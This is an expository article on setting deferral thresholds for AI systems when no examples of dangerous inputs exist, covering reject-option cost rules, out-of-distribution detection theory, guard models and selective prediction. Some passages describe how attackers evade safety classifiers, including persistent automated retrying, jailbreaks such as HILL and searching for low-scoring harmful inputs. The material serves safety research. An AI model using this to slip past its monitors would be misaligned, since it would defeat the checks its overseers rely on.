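# Calibrating when an AI should defer without samples of the cases it must catch

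## Deferral thresholds and why the dangerous cases are missing

An automated system defers when it decides not to act on its own judgement. Examples are an image classifier that leaves a scan to a radiologist, a chatbot that refuses a request, and a software agent that asks before it deletes a folder. Most such systems compute a number for each input, the *score*, and defer when it crosses a fixed value, the *threshold*. The theory goes back to 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out the best possible rule for pattern-recognition systems. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) surveys the many methods that have followed.

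To choose a deferral threshold well, developers would want examples of both ordinary inputs, where the system should carry on, and *dangerous cases*, where it should defer because acting would do harm. Ordinary inputs are plentiful, but dangerous cases are often rare, new or not yet invented, so developers tend to set the threshold using ordinary inputs alone. This raises the question of what they can promise about dangerous cases when they used none to set the threshold.

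A system may defer because it lacks knowledge or because its answer would do harm, and the two reasons need different scores. Hendrickx and colleagues divide deferral for lack of knowledge into ambiguity rejection, where the classes overlap or the model fits the data badly, and novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike anything in the training set. Both are meant to prevent wrong answers. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same division.

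When the concern is harm, a correct answer can be the problem. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a similar arrangement for the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, with an outright block on attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A system that is unsure of its answer should pass the question to somebody more capable, but these requests go to a less capable model because the danger is that Fable would answer them well. A confidence score is of little use for deciding when to switch, since a model can be highly confident in working attack code and unsure about a harmless question on medieval tax law.

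### Setting a threshold on 10,000 ordinary requests

Take an assistant that has handled 10,000 ordinary requests, all of them harmless. These are its *benign calibration data*. A guard model gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1. The developers sort the scores, find that 100 of them lie above 0.80, and put the threshold there, so that the top 1% goes to a human reviewer. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of benign cases that the system defers, is then 1%. (Papers on guard models call it the false-positive rate.)

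Suppose 20 dangerous requests arrive. If 18 of them score above 0.80, the *catch rate* is 90% and the *miss rate* is 10%. If their senders have phrased them blandly and only two score above 0.80, the catch rate is 10%. The 10,000 benign scores, the threshold and the 1% rate on benign requests are the same in both cases. An *operating point* is the pair of rates that a threshold produces, here either (1%, 90%) or (1%, 10%). The developers chose the 1%, but the catch rate depends on how dangerous requests score, and they have no data on that.

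Researchers often summarise a score with the AUROC, the chance that a random dangerous case scores as more suspicious than a random benign one. Suppose three dangerous requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The dangerous request scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. This calculation doesn't use a threshold, so it helps compare detectors but doesn't show how many dangerous requests a detector will catch at the threshold it runs with. Suppose an assistant defers only on requests that score at least as high as the top 1% of benign ones. If all 20 dangerous requests score below that threshold but above 98% of benign requests, the assistant catches none of them, even though the AUROC is at least 0.98.

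The same is true in less extreme cases. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated nine detectors of unfamiliar images. Two had the same AUROC, 84.68%, but with thresholds that let through 95% of the familiar images, one missed 46% of the unfamiliar images and the other missed 80%.

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If nearly all sessions are harmless, that figure is also a rough upper limit on the false-alarm rate per session. But it isn't enough to calculate what share of dangerous sessions the safeguards catch.

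### Two meanings of FPR95

Much of the evidence on thresholds comes from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike a model's training data. Papers in this field often report "FPR95", the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, but they differ on which inputs count as positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar inputs as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. If the unfamiliar inputs are the dangerous cases, this is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts unfamiliar inputs as positives, so its FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at a catch rate of 95%.

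For the assistant, an FPR95 of 20% could mean that reviewers read 500 of the 10,000 ordinary requests and miss one dangerous request in five, or that they must read 2,000 of the 10,000 to catch 95% of the dangerous ones. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found studies that cite one another but switch between the two calculations without saying so. They proposed the name FPR95-ID for when the in-distribution (familiar) inputs are the positives, and FPR95-OOD for when the out-of-distribution inputs are. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues noticed the same inconsistency and found papers that never state which calculation they use.

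The two versions also require different data. A developer can set the FPR95-ID threshold with familiar inputs alone and needs unfamiliar ones only to measure the result, but setting the FPR95-OOD threshold requires unfamiliar inputs.

### The cut-off that costs imply

Sending the top 1% to review sets a budget, but nothing in the assistant's situation makes 1% the right one. Chow's approach instead derives the threshold from the costs of acting and deferring. Let *p* be the probability that acting on a particular request does harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of a review, and assume that the reviewer always decides correctly. The expected loss from acting is *pL*, while deferring costs *c* whether or not the request is harmful. The assistant should therefore defer when *pL* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/*L*. If the two are equal, either choice is fine. *Optimal strategies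 for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule: find the answer with the smallest expected loss, and abstain if that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining.

If a review costs $5 and the possible loss is $100,000, the cut-off for deferring is a one in 20,000 chance of that loss. If the possible loss grows to $1 million, the cut-off falls to one in 200,000, so the assistant should defer more. Anthropic similarly chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's cyber capabilities had increased, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses.

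The 1% budget allows 100 reviews per 10,000 requests, which cost $500. The reviews therefore break even if they prevent one $100,000 loss in every two million requests. They may well be worth the money, but that depends on how many dangerous requests arrive and on the catch rate, and the developers know neither.

The developers would struggle to estimate *p* from the traffic they have. If the average request sat exactly at the cut-off of one in 20,000, a sample of 10,000 requests would contain half a dangerous request on average, and none about 61% of the time. A clean log of that size is therefore compatible with traffic that deserves review throughout. To conclude with 95% confidence that the average is below the cut-off, the developers would need about 60,000 checked requests with no harmful ones among them. That would still bound only the average. Chow's rule requires the probability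 for each request given what that request looks like, and the developers can't estimate that without knowing what dangerous requests look like.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold *p* falls, not on its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this for ordinary two-class problems. With a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that a probability exceeds 0.8, and whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96 changes nothing. This helps when the training data contain plenty of both classes, but it helps the assistant little, because deciding whether *p* is above or below one in 20,000 for a request already requires comparing how often dangerous and benign requests look like it. Hendrickx and colleagues consider Chow's rule inappropriate when a model has only estimated the probabilities, because the rule assumes true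 ones. They prefer a method that reads the threshold off the ROC curve, which plots true-positive against false-positive rates and has the AUROC as the area under it, but drawing that curve also requires labelled examples of both classes.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, show exactly which quantities are missing. They extend the cost rule to a stream that mixes familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, and prove that the best policy is to defer when

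*r*(*x*) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · *g*(*x*) > ε₁.

Here *r*(*x*) is the expected loss from ordinary mistakes on a familiar input, and π is the share of inputs in the stream that are unfamiliar. The ratio *g*(*x*) is the probability of *x* among unfamiliar inputs divided by its probability among familiar ones. Finally, ε₁ is the loss from deferring a familiar input, ε₂ the loss from acting on an unfamiliar one, and ε₃ the loss from correctly deferring an unfamiliar one.

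We can apply this to the assistant by treating dangerous requests as the unfamiliar inputs, ignoring ordinary mistakes, and keeping the earlier dollar figures. If one request in a million is dangerous, the assistant should defer only those that are at least 50 times as typical of dangerous traffic as of benign traffic. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the required ratio drops to 0.5, so the assistant should defer every request that is not at least twice as typical of benign traffic as of dangerous traffic. A guess at the frequency could easily be off by a factor of 100, which is enough to turn one policy into the other. Benign data supply only the denominator of *g*(*x*). Franc and colleagues also offer a version that replaces the costs with limits on the two error rates. This version doesn't need π, but it limits the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts, so it still needs their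 distribution.

### Three reasons for the absence

Some dangerous cases are missing only because they are rare. The developers may know what a request for help with emptying a stranger's bank account looks like, but if such requests make up one in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Reviewing more requests would fix this, but it is slow and expensive. To find 50 real examples by reading everything, reviewers would have to read about five million requests, which would cost $25 million at $5 per review.

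Other cases are of a kind nobody has encountered. Hendrickx and colleagues mention training sets that cannot cover every situation, sensors that break, and drift, the gradual change of the data over time. Collecting more ordinary traffic does not help, because ten million requests from before a new kind of danger appeared contain no more examples of it than ten thousand do. Developers also cannot safely substitute some other collection of odd inputs. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several leading detectors on different sets of supposedly unfamiliar images and found that the choice of set could change how the detectors ranked. They also point out that what counts as unfamiliar depends on the trained model as well as the subject matter, which makes a representative set hard to specify in advance.

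The third reason is that an adversary can choose the case after the developers have set the threshold. Because the threshold influences which cases arrive, there is no fixed population of dangerous cases to sample from, even in principle. Anthropic expects motivated adversaries for Fable 5, and in one of its internal tests an automated attacker imitates them by working on a short hacking task for 400 turns, restarting and rewinding whenever the safeguards block it. Such persistence can succeed even against a high catch rate. If the assistant caught 99% of dangerous attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one through after 69 tries.

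Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can make them expensive. For some categories, Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers block before any output appears, which it says is to disrupt coordinated attacks. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak (a general method for getting round the safeguards), but Anthropic also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief testing. Results like these measure how well the safeguards catch attempts by particular people making a particular amount of effort.

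### Known and unknown unknowns

The developers' position also depends on which examples they have. A *known unknown* is a kind of case outside the system's task of which they have examples, and an *unknown unknown* is a kind they have never seen before deployment. Papers use these terms differently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) applies "known unknowns" to a model that merely allows for the existence of further classes, even if developers have no examples of them. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) requires examples, and adds a category for classes that developers have a description of but no sample, such as an attack that a safety team has read about but never seen.

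Rare cases of a familiar kind are usually known unknowns, because someone has recorded an example. An attacker can use known or unknown unknowns. When an outside partner of Anthropic sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, some of them using 30 public jailbreak techniques, the model complied with none. This is good evidence about how the model handles public techniques, which are known unknowns, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a technique devised next year.

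A face-recognition experiment shows how far apart the two can be. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an airport camera that compares passers-by with a watch-list of criminals. Airport staff, who walk past every day, are known unknowns, and most passengers are unknown unknowns. The system should ignore both groups. To imitate this, the researchers divided the people in a public photograph collection into 602 to recognise, 1,070 known unknowns and 4,096 unknown unknowns, and kept all pictures of the last group out of training.

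Linear discriminant analysis learned to separate the 602 people from one another and from a single extra class that held all the known unknowns. It rejected new pictures of the known unknowns very well but failed on the people it had never seen. The extreme value machine estimates how far the region of similar images extends around each enrolled face, and rejects whatever falls outside. It handled both groups with similar precision.

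## What benign data can and cannot determine

The pictures of enrolled faces could not guarantee that the extreme value machine would reject strangers, because a stranger may look exactly like someone on the watch-list. The same limit applies to every deferral rule and every kind of benign data, as a short argument shows.

### The argument step by step

Benign data determine the false-alarm rate of any fixed rule, however its score works. If a rule defers 100 of 10,000 benign requests, its long-run false-alarm rate very probably lies between 0.8% and 1.2%, provided that future benign traffic resembles the sample. (Conformal methods, which have their own section below, turn this estimate into a guarantee.)

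If the rule lets the AI handle even some inputs without deferring, every dangerous case could be among them, and the catch rate would then be zero.

Benign data cannot rule out that possibility because, as with the assistant, the data are the same however dangerous requests score. A method that uses only benign data must therefore pick the same rule in every case. A guarantee has to hold in all of those cases, so no method can guarantee a useful catch rate from benign data alone.

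An assistant that sends a random 1% of requests to review catches 1% of the dangerous ones on average, whatever they look like. No rule with a 1% false-alarm rate can guarantee a higher catch rate. Let *d*(*x*) be the probability that a rule defers on request *x*. The false-alarm rate is the average of *d* over benign requests. If all dangerous requests took the form for which *d* is smallest, the catch rate would equal that minimum, which cannot exceed the average.

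Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for practically any score, some distribution of unfamiliar inputs differs from the benign one yet produces exactly the same distribution of scores. The catch rate then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5. This is possible because many different inputs share a score. For example, benign traffic might reach a score of 0.4 through thousands of different requests, while a dangerous stream reaches it just as often through a single request, and the same can be true at every other score. The result holds even if the developer knows the benign distribution perfectly, so neither more benign data nor a better model of that data would help.

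This result concerns decisions about one case at a time. Developers can often tell from a large batch of new traffic that the mix has changed, even if they can't tell which requests are responsible. But the assistant has to decide on each request as it arrives.

### Which assumptions would block the conclusion

The developers can lose their only guarantee, the one about false alarms, if benign traffic changes or if the supposedly benign sample contains dangerous requests that nobody noticed.

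The claim that all dangerous inputs could be among those the system handles is easier to dispute, because this worst case may not occur in practice. If an assistant answers only questions about capital cities and defers on everything else, its developers can be fairly sure that it handles nothing dangerous. But they know this from considering what harm an answer could do, not from counting benign requests. This reasoning becomes harder as a system handles a wider range of inputs.

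The worst case is also more realistic than it looks, because adversaries search the handled region for dangerous inputs. They can succeed only if some harmful input scores low. Whether such inputs exist depends on how the score relates to harm, and benign data contain no evidence about that.

Developers can therefore avoid this conclusion only by adding an assumption that connects benign cases to dangerous ones. They might assume that dangerous inputs differ from benign ones by some minimum distance, that dangerous inputs are spread evenly over some space, or that simulated examples resemble real ones. They then need to know which assumptions are strong enough and how much benign data each requires.

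### An agent that sees only the amount of an invoice

Suppose an agent pays invoices and sees only their amounts. Genuine amounts follow a bell curve centered on $500, with a standard deviation of $50. The developers want a 1% false-alarm rate. They could get it by having the agent defer on any amount above $616, or on any amount outside the range from $371 to $629. The table gives each rule's catch rate for four patterns of fraud.

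| Fraudulent amounts | Defer above $616 | Defer outside $371–$629 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around $600, same spread | 37% | 28% |
| Bell curve around $400, same spread | under 0.001% | 28% |
| Same bell curve as genuine amounts | 1% | 1% |
| Always exactly $500 | 0% | 0% |

The genuine invoices are identical in all four rows, so they give no reason to prefer either rule. Even a developer who knew that fraud clusters around $600 could not separate it from genuine invoices without error, because the two curves overlap. A cut at $550 would defer 16% of genuine invoices and pay 16% of fraudulent ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that every test makes some errors whenever two distributions overlap.

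Now suppose that genuine amounts always lie between $400 and $600 and fraudulent ones always lie outside that range. The agent can pay any invoice between the smallest and largest genuine amounts seen so far and defer on the rest. It then catches all fraud, because the interval it accepts never extends beyond the genuine range. It also raises few false alarms, because a new genuine invoice triggers one only if its amount is a new high or low. After *n* genuine invoices, the chance of that is at most 2/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.02% for *n* = 10,000.

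Benign data can be enough, but only because of what the developers assumed about fraud. If the company receives monthly bills near $100 and annual bills near $1,000, a fraudulent $500 invoice is far from both groups but still falls inside the accepted interval.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study which assumptions are enough for a method to learn detection from familiar inputs alone. They consider a set of possible situations, each pairing a distribution of familiar inputs with one of unfamiliar inputs, and a set of rules from which the developer may choose. Detection is *learnable* if there is a method whose expected loss approaches the lowest loss achievable by any available rule as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set. They show that detection cannot meet this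 standard for all distributions at once, although ordinary supervised learning can.

Their proof relies on a necessary condition. Take a rule *h* that only accepts or defers, with false-alarm rate *F*(*h*) and miss rate *M*(*h*), and let π again be the share of unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable only if, for every π below 1,

min [(1 − π)*F*(*h*) + π*M*(*h*)] = (1 − π) min *F*(*h*) + π min *M*(*h*),

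where each minimum is over the available rules. In other words, one rule must be able to do as well as possible on both kinds of error at the same time. The condition is necessary because the familiar data look the same whatever π is, so the method has to settle on a rule that is nearly optimal for all values of π.

The overlapping invoices violate this condition. With fraud around $600 and π at one half, the left side is 0.16, the error of the cut at $550. The right side is zero, because paying everything causes no false alarms and deferring on everything causes no misses. This kind of overlap makes detection unlearnable over the set of all situations, for any set of rules that offers a real choice about when to defer. Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for AUROC.

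Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the available rules have a finite VC dimension (a measure of complexity, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way), can defer on any given input, and can accept infinitely many inputs. Standard neural networks of a fixed size meet these conditions. For them, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and that a large enough network then suffices. Invoices of up to $1,000 in whole cents have 100,000 possible amounts, so the agent could eventually see every genuine amount and defer on all others. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible requests of 100 words, so finiteness doesn't help the assistant in practice.

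If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and inputs stay within a bounded space, detection is learnable if and only if each familiar distribution meets one condition. A single rule must come close to the best on both kinds of error, whatever unfamiliar inputs accompany that distribution. Detection is also learnable if some available rule of limited complexity makes no errors and the two kinds of input together cover a known space with a density between two fixed positive limits. The lower limit means that unfamiliar inputs turn up at some minimum rate wherever familiar ones do not, so a rule that accepts the familiar inputs and as little else as possible will work. A guaranteed gap between the two kinds of input also helps. Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different algorithms.

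### How many benign samples are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this picture too pessimistic and distinguish two standards of success. Under *uniform* learnability, the developer can specify in advance a sample size large enough for every situation in the set. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the method eventually stops and is probably close to correct, but the number of samples it needs depends on a distribution the developer doesn't know.

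Suppose that every fraudulent amount differs by more than $20 from every genuine one. The agent can then pay any invoice within $20 of a genuine amount it has seen without ever paying a fraudulent one. If all genuine amounts lie within a known range of $1,000, a limited number of these intervals covers them, so the developers can calculate a sufficient sample size beforehand. If genuine amounts could lie anywhere, they might form any number of separate clusters, so no single sample size is enough for every case, and detection is learnable only non-uniformly. The table gives the main results for inputs described by two or more numbers.

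| Assumption about benign and dangerous inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| A known minimum gap separates them | Yes | Yes, if the benign region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one kind varies smoothly within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the benign region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the benign region is convex (without holes or dents) | No | No |
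| As in the row above, and benign inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri show how strict the first row is. Without a further assumption, no method can get its expected error below π(1 − π) in every situation. If 1% of inputs are dangerous (π = 0.01), no method can guarantee an expected error below 0.99%, and a system that never defers already has an error of 1%. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a sufficiently simple set of rules contains a perfect one. In their counterexample, each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. However many benign numbers a method has seen, the forbidden number could still be any of infinitely many others.

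The invoice example was easy because each input was a single number. A convex region is then an interval, and two records mark out nearly all of it. With two numbers per input, nearly all benign cases might lie exactly on the edge of a disc. The natural rule accepts the polygon formed by the benign points seen so far, but that polygon touches the disc's edge only at its corners. The rule therefore defers on almost every new benign case, however many it has seen.

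Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this sort. That is plausible, but developers can check only some of those properties with benign data alone. From a sample of genuine invoices, they can estimate how widely genuine amounts range and how smoothly they vary, but not whether fraudulent amounts stay $20 away from genuine ones.

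### Why low probability is not a neutral criterion

Deferring on whatever is improbable under the benign distribution implicitly assumes that dangerous inputs are uniformly distributed, though the rule is commonly used to avoid assumptions about danger. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of benign inputs and *q*(*x*) that of dangerous ones. For a given false-alarm rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best rule defers where *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is highest. This is the ratio *g*(*x*) in the cost rule of Franc and colleagues. If *q* is the same everywhere, the ratio is highest where *p* is lowest, so deferring on the least probable inputs is optimal. If *q* varies, a developer who uses this rule is still treating it as constant.

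Whether danger is spread evenly also depends on how one describes the inputs. Suppose that 1% of genuine invoices are for $5 to $15 and 10% are for $500 to $1,500, spread evenly within each range. The density per dollar is 0.001 in the lower range and 0.0001 in the upper one, so if danger is spread evenly per dollar, the agent should defer on the larger invoices first. But a developer could equally well record the natural logarithm of each amount. The density on that scale is the density per dollar times the amount, which is 0.01 at $10 and 0.1 at $1,000. If danger is spread evenly on that scale, the agent should defer on the smaller invoices first, even though the invoices are the same.

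Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, with unlimited data, a sound method should flag the same cases under any reversible change of coordinates. Methods that use density fail this test. Under mild conditions, some change of coordinates makes the benign density the same everywhere, and others can give each point almost any density. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

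One of their examples is an image made mostly of near-black pixels, with a few white ones. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the black pixels are spread over many shades, so each shade of black has the same density as white, about 0.001. Only one dark grey has a lower density, 0.0001, so a density rule flags that grey and not the white pixels.

The same difficulty affects typicality tests, which flag inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in dividing the benign density by an explicit background density. This ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the developer has to guess how anomalies are distributed.

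A more accurate density model doesn't remove the problem and can make detection worse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use two bell curves in the same relation as the genuine invoices and the fraud around $600. A model centred correctly on $500 scores very small invoices as no less suspicious than very large ones, and its AUROC is about 0.86. If the developer moves the model's centre far below zero, it fits genuine invoices very poorly but ranks invoices as more suspicious the larger they are, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. Li and colleagues also found that one model of familiar images became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones as they deliberately degraded it.

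Researchers disagree about how much this explains the failures of real density models. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles have assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models. They think the photograph collection would never contain a house number, however large it grew. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero and detect them all. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two kinds of picture are completely separate, since adding even slight random noise to either makes every image possible. If Zhang and colleagues are right, better models would solve this problem, but they wouldn't help with dangerous inputs that overlap with benign ones.

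### Atypical inputs and dangerous inputs

Many detectors reuse a classifier trained on familiar classes instead of modeling density. Some measure how far the classifier's internal features for an input are from those it produced in training, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about which familiar label applies. Li and colleagues argue that these are the wrong things to measure, because neither is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

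A classifier's features may not be informative enough to detect unfamiliar cases. In one experiment, a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but a standard measure of distance between features separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier had not learned the details that distinguish cats from dogs because it didn't need them to tell cats from trucks.

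A classifier's uncertainty about an image's label is an unreliable sign that the image is unfamiliar, because the classifier can be unsure about a familiar photograph that contains several objects and confident about an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, detectors based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Averaging over many plausible versions of a classifier doesn't solve this, because their predictions converge as familiar data accumulate, which makes differences between them less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

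Better features help, and Li and colleagues accept that training on broad data generally improves detection. But the developer still has to know which features to use. The researchers selected the most informative ones using the unfamiliar images, which a developer with only familiar data cannot do. This selection raised the AUROC of the distance measure by more than ten points on average, but features selected for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse on others.

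A further problem for deferral is that an input can come from a different distribution and still be harmless. A harmless request in an unusual dialect is atypical, and a politely worded request for attack code may be typical. Supporters of these methods can reply that danger and atypicality often occur together in practice, and *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for this. Its guard, T3, learns only from safe prompts, about 40,000 of them. Three language models convert each prompt into a list of numbers, and T3 measures how close the result is to those of the nearest safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must depart from ordinary language to work.

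On six collections of toxic text, one version of T3 reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99. Some of that performance may reflect where the text came from, since several collections consist of social-media posts and the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant. A harder test used HILL, a jailbreak that rewrites harmful commands as innocent-looking questions from a learner, and T3 still achieved an AUROC of 0.98. This is evidence that an attack can look ordinary to a person but atypical to a detector, although HILL's inventors were not trying to evade T3.

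The correlation does not hold when harmful text closely resembles safe text. On XSTest, where harmful prompts are phrased much like harmless ones, the two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68. Ganguly and colleagues also tried a dataset of paired chatbot replies, using the preferred replies as safe examples and the rejected ones as harmful. But the preferred replies contained a lot of profanity, and no method did much better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that methods of this kind fail when safe and harmful content overlap, which agrees with the theorems of Fang and colleagues.

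The results also show that the same false-alarm rate can give very different catch rates for different kinds of harmful text. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the version of T3 with the higher scores on toxic text catches 95% of OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts. On XSTest, the same version has an AUROC of 0.58, so it can catch at most 60% at that false-alarm rate, because a higher catch rate would by itself push the AUROC above 0.58. Ganguly and colleagues had to score harmful prompts to find the 95% figure.

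## Bounding the error rate among the cases the system handles itself

Using only a sample of ordinary cases with known right answers, developers can guarantee that the system's error rate on the cases it handles itself does not exceed a chosen limit. Researchers call this approach *selective prediction*. Developers cannot guarantee a catch rate from benign data.

*Coverage* is the share of inputs the system handles itself, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those inputs. An assistant that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 of them wrong has 80% coverage and 5% selective risk. If it answers only when it is more confident, its coverage falls, and its selective risk usually falls too. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve.

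The shape of the curve depends on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores for a classifier of ImageNet photographs. When the classifier answered on 60% of the images, its error rate was 10% if the score was its highest output. The error rate was more than 20% if the score was based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

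### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

If a developer grades 2,000 answers and chooses the loosest threshold with an observed error rate below the target, the true error rate may still exceed the target, because the observed rate differs from the true one by chance. The more thresholds the developer tries, the more likely it is that one of them has an observed rate below the target only by luck.

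Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for both problems. It takes a trained classifier, a set of labelled examples, a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. It sorts the examples by confidence and tries the middle value as the threshold. If *k* of the *n* examples above that threshold are errors, it computes the rate *b* at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

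Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*.

This *b* is an upper bound on the true error rate. If it is below the target, the algorithm tries a looser threshold; otherwise it tries a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. With 5,000 examples this takes 13 steps, so the algorithm uses δ/13 in each to keep the total chance of a wrong bound below δ.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with δ = 0.1%. Their classifier got about 6.5% of all images wrong. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

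Several language-model papers from 2026 use fixed-sequence testing to avoid dividing δ among the thresholds. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to choosing thresholds. The developer orders the thresholds, usually from strictest to loosest, before seeing which answers are wrong. The procedure tests each threshold in turn with the full δ, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. It can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

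Each test needs an upper bound on the error rate. The simplest is Hoeffding's,

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of graded answers above the threshold. Suppose the developers have graded 2,000 answers and want an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05.

| Confidence required | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
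|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 500 | 15 | 3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| 0.70 | 1,400 | 112 | 8% | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| 0.60 | 1,700 | 187 | 11% | 14.0% | 12.3% |

With Hoeffding's bound, the scan stops at 0.70, so the developers set the threshold to 0.80 and the assistant answers half of all questions. The exact bound, which Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm uses, allows a threshold of 0.70, and the assistant then answers 70% of questions. If the developers had instead divided δ among 100 candidate thresholds, Hoeffding's bound at 0.80 would have been 12.2%, and none of the four thresholds would have passed.

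*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scans thresholds this way for question answering, using the exact bound. Its guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution.

Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, measured how much dividing δ can reduce coverage. Basu tested an agent that reuses stored responses when a classifier is confident about what the user wants, and otherwise calls a language model. On a dataset of 1,102 user commands with a 10% target, the agent could use stored responses for 73.8% of commands when Basu divided δ, and for 94.0% with fixed-sequence testing. The target limits wrong stored responses as a share of *all* commands, which is weaker than a limit on selective risk. For example, an agent that used stored responses for half of all commands could meet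 the 10% target even if one in five of those responses were wrong.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* offers a different kind of guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider any loss that cannot exceed some maximum *B* and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Given the losses *L*₁ to *L*ₙ on the calibration cases, the method chooses the least cautious setting at which

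(*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. If no setting qualifies, it uses the most cautious one.

To see why this works, suppose the developers also knew the loss on the next case. They could choose the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases is at most α. Under exchangeability (the assumption that shuffling the calibration and deployment cases together wouldn't change their joint distribution), the next case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. The developers don't know that loss, so the method uses the maximum possible loss, *B*, in its place. This can only make the setting more cautious, which never increases the loss, so the bound still holds. With 1,000 calibration cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 10%, the calibration losses can total at most 99.1.

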